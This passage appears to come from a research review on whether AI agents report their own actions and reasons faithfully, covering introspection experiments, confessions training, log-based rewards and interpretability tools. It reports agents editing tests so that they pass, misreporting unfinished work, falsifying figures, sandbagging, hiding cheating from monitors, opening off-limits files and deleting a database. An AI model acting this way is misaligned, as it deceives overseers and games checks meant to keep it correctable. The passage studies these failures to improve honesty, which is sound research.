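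An answer based only on the transcript and general knowledge may well be correct, but anyone else with the same transcript could have made the same guess. The model also doesn't have to check that the action happened, whereas SHRDLU refused to explain a drop it had never made. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, discusses the *privileged access hypothesis*, the idea that a model's internal states hold information about its own computation that it can learn to put into words. If this is right, a model could sometimes explain its actions better than an outsider can.

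### The same problem in people

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson tested people's explanations in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

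Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation apply a general theory of what makes someone choose a product. They cited experiments in which outsiders who only heard a description of the situation named much the same causes as the participants. If the participants had private knowledge of the causes, they should have done better than the outsiders. Researchers can compare a model's explanations with those of outsiders in the same way.

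### Predicting what the system will do in other cases

An explanation should help a reader predict what the system will do when the case changes. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes for penguins too. If it answers no, the explanation misrepresented how the model handles such questions.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this property *counterfactual simulatability* and measures it in two ways. *Precision* is the share of a reader's predictions that match what the model does, leaving out cases where the explanation gives no basis for a prediction. *Generality* is the variety of cases the reader can predict. "Eagles can fly" would be a precise but nearly useless explanation, because it covers only eagles. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had low precision, and the ones people found more plausible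 were not more precise.

A reader can often guess what a model will do without any explanation, so later experiments measure how much an explanation improves the predictions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the new answer. It then predicts again with the explanation added. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar design with both people and language models as predictors.

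A programmer could apply this to the coding agent's answer, "The expected value was out of date, so I updated it." The results below are invented.

| Change to the run | Prediction without the explanation | Prediction with it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment shows that someone confirmed the expected value yesterday | Edits the test | Leaves the test alone | Edits the test |
| The request asks for a repair to the handler, not the test | Leaves the test alone | Edits the test | Leaves the test alone |
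| A new specification gives a different value | Edits the test | Edits the test | Edits the test |

The programmer makes three correct predictions without the explanation and one with it. A real test would need many more cases, but this pattern would suggest that the agent's explanation was misleading.

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Katie Matton and colleagues compare explanations with causes more directly. They use a language model to identify the main pieces of information in a question, such as a job candidate's gender, age and experience, and to rewrite the question with one piece changed. The change in the answers measures that piece's actual effect. The share of explanations that name it as an influence measures its claimed effect. An explanation method scores well if the pieces with the largest actual effects are also the ones it names most often.

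Tests that change one piece of information in a question have found explanations that hid the influence of social identity behind other traits, and explanations of medical answers that were misleading about which evidence had mattered. Unlike hint tests, these tests examine information that is naturally part of the question. Their main difficulty is that changing one piece of information can change others. For example, changing a patient's age in a medical case may also make some diseases less likely.

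### Comparing self-descriptions with behavior

In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared what agents said about their habits with what they did. The researchers ran agents three times on each of 86 everyday tasks, with a simulated user who could answer questions and ask for revisions. A language model then labeled each run on 23 dimensions, such as when the agent asked questions and whether it checked its first result. Fourteen of the tested models also answered a multiple-choice question about each dimension ten times. The researchers asked them to report what they usually did, not what an ideal assistant would do.

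On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behavior on 50.9 percent of the dimensions, compared with the 33.3 percent expected from random answers. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, at 69.6 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, at 34.8 percent. The table shows some of the largest differences, averaged over the models.

| Behavior | Share of answers that claimed it | Share of applicable runs that showed it |
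|---|---|---|
| Admits its own mistake when the user finds a problem | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| States a conclusion along with its uncertainty or limits | 100% | 31.3% |
| Asks the user questions both before and after its first answer | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Explains conflicting requirements and offers an alternative | 100% | 42.8% |
| Applies the user's requirements inconsistently | 67.9% | 27.4% |

Most of these errors make the models look better, but the last one doesn't. A bias toward looking good therefore can't explain all of them, and Song and colleagues don't claim that it does.

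Song and colleagues also compared each model's answers with the behavior of the other 13 models. The match was 48.7 percent, so a model's answers fitted its own behavior only slightly better than that of other models. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 5, whose answers matched its own behavior on 56.5 percent of the dimensions and other models' behavior on 31.8 percent, which could be a sign of real self-knowledge. But with 14 models and only 23 dimensions, one model could show a large gap partly by chance, and six models' answers matched other models' behavior better than their own. The labels also contain some errors, since they agreed with the majority of human annotators in only 83.5 percent of the cases checked.

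Blandfort and Pawar (2026) focused on the comparison with outsiders in *Strangers to Themselves*. They tested twelve model versions on nine evaluations of behaviors such as lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Each model predicted how often it would behave in a certain way under different conditions. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

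| Information given | Model predicting its own behavior | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured behavior in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28, Claude Sonnet 4 using the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, asked about AI agents in general |

Asking a model about itself never gave better predictions than the alternative. When the models had the exact questions, the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answer did, with a correlation of 0.35. The models were much like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, who did no better than outsiders. For harmful behaviors, models gave estimates about 15 percentage points lower when asked "how often would you do this?" than when asked about agents in general.

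The second row of the table supports giving the record to someone other than the agent. Claude Sonnet 4 may simply have been a better forecaster than some of the models it analyzed. But Blandfort and Pawar also found that models did no better with their own record than with another model's, so the useful information was in the record.

Both studies concern general habits. A coding agent explaining a single edit can read the transcript of that edit, which should make the task easier, but the transcript would help an outside analyst just as much.

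### The addition example

A researcher who can look inside a model can compare its explanation with the computation itself. Anthropic researchers did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95.

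When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Its training text contains many descriptions of that method, while the two-path method developed inside the network as it learned to produce correct sums. Training did nothing in particular to connect the model's descriptions of addition with the method it uses.

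A prediction test would probably miss this error. A reader who believed the explanation would expect the model to add other small numbers correctly, and it usually would. The two methods would differ mainly in their mistakes, since a poor estimate could put the answer off by exactly ten. Good predictions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful.

The example covers only a case where the model gave the sum immediately, without written steps. If it had first written out the carrying and then used those steps to reach the answer, the school method could have been a faithful explanation.

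### Predicting oneself and reporting learned preferences

Other experiments suggest that models can have information about themselves that outsiders lack. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether it would choose the short-term or the long-term option. They then trained a second model to predict the first one's answers from the same behavioral data. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second did on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones.

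This result doesn't show that the first model could explain its choices. It might have worked out its answer internally and then reported one feature of it, as a person can say which of two meals they would order without knowing why. Its advantage might also come from similarity rather than from examining its own state, because models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and the first model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) attributes this objection to Song and colleagues, a different group from the one behind AGENTHABIT.

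Other tests found no advantage. In one, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Their judgments tracked their own internal probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models had to tell whether text was generated at a high or low *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next piece of text. They were no better at judging their own setting than another model's, and seem to have relied on what high-temperature text generally looks like.

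Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to testing explanations, because they asked what had driven a choice. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make. "Macbeth", for example, was buying a condo. Each character gave random weights to five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area.
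2. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never stated the weights.
3. They had the models make 5,000 new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were actually applying.
4. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

The reported and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense couldn't have produced this result, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The models also couldn't work out the weights from their earlier choices, because those were not in the conversation. Before the training in step 2, their answers had almost no relationship to the weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01).

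Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result for people on a similar task is about 0.80, so people can sometimes report their reasons fairly well. The training also improved the models' reports about decisions for which they had no planted preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is promising, but common sense can help with ordinary preferences, so the comparison with an outsider would be especially useful there.

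A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for only about 29 percent of the variation in the actual ones (0.54² = 0.29). The researchers also do not claim that the models introspected. Training a model to act on a preference may also have taught it to describe that preference, without any examination of the decision as it happened. The difference may not matter to a developer who wants to know whether a model generally favors passing tests over correct code. It matters more for a single action, such as the edit to the test, where an unusual cause could have outweighed the general preference.

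### Planted concepts and disowned words

Lindsey changed a model's internal state to test whether its report depends on that state at a particular moment. To obtain a pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded the model's activations when it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might plant a thought in its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

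A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported a planted thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept. Otherwise it could have started writing about bread because of the added pattern, then inferred the planted thought from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best strength and location for the pattern. In 100 trials without a planted pattern, no response from the released Claude models claimed to detect one. In one failed trial with the pattern for "ocean", the response read, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning planted thoughts, just two of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

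In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and name a word that came to mind, but he inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually replied that it was an accident. It was more likely to say it had meant the word if he had also planted the pattern for "bread" in its activations for the earlier sentence. Planting the pattern after the word had no such effect, so the model's reply must have depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

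But when the model accepted the word, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, when in fact Lindsey had put it there. A model can therefore draw on its internal state to decide whether it meant to do something and still give a false reason for doing it.

Later work found that models anyone can download can also detect planted concepts, but raised doubts about what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on large Qwen and Llama models. The table shows the highest rates they found at any layer of the network.

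| Model | Reports a planted thought | Names the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things with no clear relation to the planted concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual happened but mostly guess what it was. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

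Their control questions show how easily such results can mislead. At many layers, planting a concept made the models report a planted thought in another model about as often as in themselves. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel that it had hands. In 16.3 percent of coherent responses, it agreed that Donald Trump was planting thoughts in a cow. Genuine detection rates were higher, so the effect is probably real at some settings, but part of it comes from a greater tendency to answer yes.

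*Latent Introspection* (2026) also reproduced Lindsey's main finding in a smaller Qwen model. It cites the further objection that models that detect planted patterns cannot reliably distinguish them from matching changes to the text they read. If so, the models would be detecting anything unusual, rather than planted patterns specifically.

An alarm of this kind would do little to explain the edit to the test. If the wording of the programmer's request led to the edit, that was an ordinary influence, and there may have been nothing strange to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favorable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable, which seems a fair reading of these experiments. An agent's explanation of its own action may contain information that nobody else has, but a user cannot tell from the answer when it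 does.

### Explanations from outside the model

Researchers can also use a separate program to explain a model's output, rather than rely on the model's own explanation. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each piece of the input contributed to a prediction. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model for inputs close to the original.

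SHAP divides credit for a model's output among the pieces of the input, using a rule from game theory. Suppose a model gives loan applicants an average approval score of 0.30. Adding one applicant's income raises the score to 0.50, adding only the credit history raises it to 0.40, and adding both raises it to 0.80. Income contributes 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.30. The same calculation gives the credit history 0.20, and the two shares add up to the full increase of 0.50.

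These methods test the model's behavior instead of asking the model about it, but their explanations can still be wrong. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built classifiers to make these methods give misleading explanations. The altered copies of cases that the methods create often combine values that rarely occur together in real cases, so a classifier could recognize most of them. It decided real cases by race and the copies by a harmless feature, which made the explanations point to the harmless feature.

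Slack and colleagues built their classifiers to deceive, but the weakness also matters for systems that weren't built that way, because a model's response to strange inputs may be a poor guide to its response to normal ones. Testing is harder still for agents because one action can depend on thousands of words of earlier conversation.

### Translating internal activity into text

A newer kind of tool turns a model's activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy writes a description of a set of activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

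The researchers used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test, although the model had not written that it was being tested. They then checked these findings with independent methods.

Those checks are necessary because the training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but a description could still contain a false detail that does little harm to the reconstruction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that some standard tests of such tools can be passed without access to the model's activations, presumably because the surrounding text gives away the answer. A good score on one of those tests could therefore reflect guessing, just as a model's self-description could.

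Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more of its effort into tools that can help with safety soon. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on translations of internal activity, but the team does not consider the translations reliable enough to be a main line of defense. The update reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a person to read and increases the need for translations. They are also needed for investigations of misconduct by AI systems, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

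A developer could translate into text the activations from just before the model issued the command to edit the test. If the text mentioned an outdated value, it would be better evidence than the agent's later explanation because it would come from the moment of the decision. But it would still show only what the activations represented. To test whether the idea of an outdated value caused the edit, the developer would need to intervene, such as by removing that idea from the activations and seeing whether the model still made the edit.

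## Training models to report their actions and reasons accurately

A developer can check a model's reports one by one, or try to train the model to make fewer false ones. Much of this training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that runs tests.

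### How ordinary reward can teach false reports

A grader that sees only the final report can reward an agent for claiming work it never did, like the earlier agent that had read only 60 of 100 files. A grader that also runs the tests is harder to fool, but it would still give full marks in the invented run, where all 40 tests pass after the agent alters one. Automatically built training tasks can have similar faults. In *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent built tasks for training other models, and some of its automatic checks gave rewards that did not reflect whether the model had met the task's requirements.

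Smyth and colleagues add that training often gives a whole run a single score. A high score makes everything in the run more likely, including any false sentences, even ones the grader never judged.

The developer could withhold the reward whenever a monitor catches the model cheating. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a simple mathematical model to show how this can teach concealment instead. Suppose an agent faces a task it cannot solve, and apparent success earns 1. The monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating and 30 percent of concealed cheating. Cheating costs the agent 0.05 in effort, and concealing it costs another 0.05. With these invented numbers, the average rewards are:

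| Action | Calculation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat openly | 1 − 0.90 − 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cheat and conceal it | 1 − 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Give up | | 0 |

The penalty would stop the cheating only if the monitor caught more than 90 percent of concealed cheating. Alternatively, the developer could reward the agent for truthfully reporting that it cannot solve the task, but the reward would have to be more than 0.60. A reward that large might lead the agent to give up on hard but solvable tasks, so Hochberg's developer also checks some of these reports. According to Hochberg, OpenAI is expanding its graders to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

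### A model that increasingly sided with its grader

Reinforcement learning could also produce a general tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, looked for this tendency in o3. The researchers used four versions of the model that OpenAI had saved during one training run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

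A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer when the grader and developer prefer the same behavior. To make the models believe that the two disagreed, the researchers trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader preferred one behavior and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in behavior between the two copies shows how strongly the model follows the grader.

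They started with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The increase was small or uncertain on some tasks.

They then tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

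| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The result was similar in a test where the model had to falsify figures in a regulatory report. The gap was small for the early version and large for the late version.

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. The 87 percent was close to its rate before the researchers planted any beliefs, so the main effect was to make it far more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This suggests that rewarding honest reports could work, but that the honesty might disappear if the model stopped expecting the reward.

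The experiment makes it more credible that rewarding apparent success causes false work reports, because the late version broke promises and falsified figures when it believed the grader wanted results. It does not show how often agents misreport their work, because the invented documents described situations much like the promise test, and neither honesty test asked the model to summarize a finished job.

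### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI described a method called *confessions*, which rewards honesty separately from task performance. After the model has answered, the developer asks it for a report on that answer. The model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate model scores the report for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and receive more for admitting that it cheated.

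OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke faults such as cheating and inventing facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess. If a tenth of the answers had broken an instruction, for example, the model would have failed to confess 44 percent of its violations.

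A model might also learn to fool the judge that scores its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the truth is usually easier to defend than a lie. If an honest solution to a programming task has a 10 percent chance of passing and a trick has a 50 percent chance, training will favor the trick. But if denying the trick fools the confession judge half the time, admitting it earns more reward as long as the judge accepts the admission more than half the time. That should be likely, because the model can show exactly how the trick worked.

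OpenAI tested this argument by using the same weak judge for both rewards. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, which the judge could not count reliably. It learned to write "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its length, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. Yet the model's confessions became more accurate, until it reported nearly every failure.

A wrong word count is easy to demonstrate, but a subtler fault may not be. Suppose the judge would discover some tampering only 1 percent of the time, but would misunderstand an honest description of it 5 percent of the time and mark the confession as inaccurate. The model would then score higher by confessing to something trivial, unless the penalty for being caught hiding the tampering were more than five times the penalty for a misunderstood confession. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026)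 makes the related theoretical point that honesty can remain the best policy when a grader's mistakes are random, but a model that learns to predict the mistakes may do better by exploiting them.

Almost all of the missing confessions OpenAI examined came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. This is only partly reassuring for work reports, because an agent that never opened a file may have nothing in its context that shows the omission.

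### Teaching a model to admit factual errors

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) *fine-tuned* GPT-4.1, meaning they continued its training on a small set of examples. For this training, they made two conversations from each of 385 school-level questions, 770 in total. The assistant answers correctly in one and incorrectly in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly.

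They then gave the model long tasks, with instructions to pursue a secret goal and not reveal it. In one task, the model had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even though it was far more expensive. When the researchers later asked about secret goals, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1 percent of the runs without a secret goal. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

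The result depended on details of the training. When the researchers trained the model only to admit wrong answers, without also training it to produce them, it revealed no details of its secret goals. Training GPT-4.1 to admit errors it did not believe it had made, on hard questions it consistently got wrong, also removed most of the benefit. Training on logs could have the same problem if the model learns to repeat the grader's verdict instead of reporting what it knows.

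The training also reduced how often the model followed the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, from 72 percent of the time to 61 percent. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids such side effects by training the honest reporting into an *adapter*, a small set of extra numbers that the developer switches on only for the report.

A more basic limitation is that the model revealed what it had been instructed to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Someone who wanted to know which flights it had booked would still need the log. Li, Phuong and Tan also warn that a goal learned in training might be harder to draw out than one written in the instructions.

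### Using internal measurements as the correct answer

To train a model to give accurate reasons, a developer needs to know the real ones. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found them by experiment:

1. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A".
2. They removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed, and to what.
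3. They trained a copy of the model to predict this result, using the recorded outcome as the correct answer.
4. They tested the copy on new questions.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the model's activations and had the trained copy predict the effect. For example, they could insert activations from "Rome is the capital of" while the model completed "Paris is the capital of". The table shows how often each model's prediction was exactly right.

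| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Removing the hint | Changing the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6 percent of cases, although the true share was about half. Training corrected the kind of omission that hint tests usually find.

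Qwen3-8B also learned to explain itself better than Llama learned to explain it, which suggests that a model has some useful access to its own processing. But the advantage may come from having similar internals rather than being the same model. Llama-3-8B described what patterns of activations in its close relative Llama-3.1-8B represented just as well as Llama-3.1-8B did.

This method is still far from explaining an agent's actions. The researchers named the hint in their question, but a programmer who asks "Why did you change the test?" does not list the possible causes. The trained copy also explains the original model's behavior, and its own behavior may have changed during training. To get the correct answers for a coding agent, the developer would have to rerun many long sessions with one thing changed.

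### Rewards that compare the report with the log

The correct answers about actions are already in the log. Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, built training tasks whose reward comes from a record that the agent cannot alter. One task resembles the invented run. The agent must write code that sorts version numbers, but one of the 17 tests contains an error, so correct code fails it. The agent has to leave the tests alone and report the result of its last test run in a fixed format. The reward is:

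```
reward = code correct × tests unchanged × report true
```

Each part is 0 or 1. To score the report, a program compares it with the recorded test run, then reruns the test conditions where the agent can't access them. Ghosh wrote 22 scripts that cheat, for example by claiming a pass after a failed run or printing a fake test summary, and confirmed that all score 0.

Claude Opus 5.5 earned the full reward in all 16 runs. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 0 in its three runs on an earlier version of the task, although two of its reports correctly said the tests had failed. Under this formula, an honest report of a failure earns no more than a lie. Developers can score the parts of the formula separately, and would need to do so to teach a weak model to report honestly.

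Another of Ghosh's tasks shows why the record should cover effects as well as commands. In 11 of 24 runs, agents opened a secrets file that their instructions had put off limits, typically by searching a whole folder with a command that did not name the file. If the reward had been based only on the text of the commands, an agent could have been rewarded for falsely claiming "I did not open the secrets file". *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that agents can also get credit for work that never happened when the reward is based on a summary of the log.

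Ghosh ran existing models on these tasks but did not train any, so we don't know whether the reward would make reports more accurate. A model trained on the tasks might also find new ways to cheat. The program checks only the lines in the fixed format, so the agent could still make false claims elsewhere in the report.

Some evidence comes from training on related tasks. Yu and colleagues rewarded a model for citing tool results, which made its citations easier to trace. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), penalizing a support agent during training for breaking the rules in its instructions reduced hallucinations from 26.7 to 17.2 percent. Neither study trained a model to report on its own completed work.

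A reward that only punishes false claims would encourage vague reports. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing any scoring method on an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report of the same work. The three reports should get the same task score but different reporting scores. For the invented run, suppose the reporting score deducts a point for each false claim and adds a point for each of three important facts the report states: five files remain unread, the handler is still broken, and the agent changed a test.

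| Report | Deductions only | Deductions and additions |
|---|---|---|
| "I checked all eight configuration files, fixed the handler, and all tests pass." | −2 | −2 |
| "I read three of eight files. The handler is still wrong, and I changed the test to make it pass." | 0 | 3 |
| "I made some edits, but there may still be problems." | 0 | 0 |

With deductions alone, the vague report scores as well as the faithful one.

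### Stated reasons are harder to train

A reward based on the log could teach the coding agent to mention that it edited the test, but the reward could not depend on whether "the expected value was out of date" was the agent's real reason. It might even teach the agent to choose reasons because no log entry contradicts them.

*EPISTEME* (2026) offers a partial remedy that does not involve training. The agent declares its intention with each tool call, and the harness compares the declaration with what the command did. This would expose an agent that said it was only reading a file and then changed it. But if the agent said it was updating an outdated value, the recorded edit would match the declaration whatever had caused the edit.

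Confessions have a similar weakness. After training, the model seemed to do worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, in which a score above 50 percent would prevent its release. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit. They consider these cases borderline, but the missing reason would matter most to someone investigating the model's behavior.

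They also found that, in many cases, a monitor was worse at detecting the influence of hints or biases on a model's answers from a confession than from the chain of thought. Internal measurements are a better basis for training a model to report its reasons, at least where an experimenter can change the suspected cause and rerun the model.

### Training the chain of thought directly

A developer could also reward honest-looking reasoning or penalize reasoning that reveals cheating. Hochberg describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalized a reasoning model whenever a second model detected cheating. After prolonged training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention. OpenAI gives this risk as its reason for leaving rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample.

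Confessions avoid some of this risk because the honesty reward applies only to the separate report. Other methods train the reasoning, but not on whether it looks honest. Li, Phuong and Tan cite an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues trained models to mention cues in the prompt. The training also made the models more open in their reasoning about exploiting flaws in the reward.

Another option is to reward reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's answers to changed questions, the idea behind *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). Reasoning that only sounds good would earn little reward, because the predictions have to match what the model does. But a false explanation could still be rewarded if it happens to give the right predictions, as Claude's account of how it adds numbers could.

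### Whether honesty spreads to other faults

A model might learn to admit only the kinds of fault it encountered in training. OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on tasks the model could not complete and rewarding it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, on long reviews that the models could have completed. When the models left a review incomplete, their reports were misleading 93.6 percent of the time. This fits the concern that training a model to admit when it can't do a task does not teach it to admit when it leaves a feasible task unfinished, although OpenAI may have trained these models differently from o3.

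However, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 770 conversations about school questions led it to reveal secret goals in much longer tasks. The model was most reliably honest when asked directly about a hidden goal and least reliably honest when asked whether it had caused harm.

Researchers have also tested self-report training on habits they trained into models. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains one adapter on many models, each with a different known habit, such as answering math questions correctly only after a password. It tests the adapter on models left out of the training. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), models trained on narrow sets of bad answers developed broader bad habits and did not report them correctly without further training. After training on self-reports, the models named the general habit in some responses ("I give false information")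 but only paraphrased a training example in others.

Models can also confess to things they did not do. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 17.5 to 20 percent of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 percent. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that made a specific, alarming confession matching none of the planted habits. A developer who rewards admissions therefore needs to test the model on work with nothing to admit and check its confessions against the log.

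## What carries over from closed toy worlds to open deployment

SHRDLU gave accurate answers about its actions without any training in honesty. Fixed procedures produced the answers, and five features of the program and its scene made them reliable:

- The program had a complete list of objects and their properties.
- Only the program's own hand could change the scene.
- Actions happened one at a time.
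- People asked questions in the same categories that the program used for its stored facts and events.
- The goals in the event memory were the goals that had produced the movements.

The table compares these conditions with the situation of two kinds of current agent, one that edits code and one that uses websites.

| Condition | Coding agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complete list of objects | Holds for files in a fixed copy, fails for outside services | Fails |
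| No outside changes | Engineers can restore it with a private copy | Fails, though saved pages help |
| One action at a time | Holds for one agent, and shared counters can order several | Holds only for the agent's own actions |
| Matching categories | Holds for "Which files did you change?", fails for "Is it fixed?" | Holds for "Which pages did you open?", fails for "Is this the best price?" |
| Stored goals drove the action | Fails | Fails |

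### What engineers can restore

A harness can list every file in a repository and save a copy of them all. An auditor can then settle a claim such as "no other file mentions this function" by searching the copy. But the code may also depend on databases, passwords and outside services that aren't on the list. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did it with a key from an unrelated file.

SHRDLU could correct a person who miscounted the blocks because it had a complete list of them, but a web agent has no list of all the pages that exist. If it looks for a cheaper flight and finds none, it can at best report that it found none on the six pages it opened. This narrower answer is still useful, and a user can check it against the log.

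Other people change code, prices and web pages while an agent works. Engineers can keep most of these changes away from a coding agent by giving it a private copy of the repository and merging its work later. They can't do this with a live website, but the harness can save each page as the agent received it.

SHRDLU had another advantage here. Minsky and Papert (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, explain that it planned its whole sequence of movements before making any of them, and dropped any step that would have prevented a later one. The robot was only a picture on a screen that picked up objects with an imaginary magnet. Nothing could go wrong once it started to move, whereas a coding agent's command can stop halfway or report success without having worked.

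When one harness runs one agent, the agent's commands run in order unless the harness allows several at once. Commands from several agents can also be put in one order if every file store the agents use keeps a counter, but outside websites won't provide one.

Matching categories are harder to restore, and SHRDLU had them partly because Winograd simplified what words meant. The program counts only what lies directly below an object's center of gravity as its support. A block that bridges two others has a gap below its center, so the program would treat it as unsupported. If a person asked what was holding the block up, the program's answer would be wrong even though it followed correctly from the stored facts.

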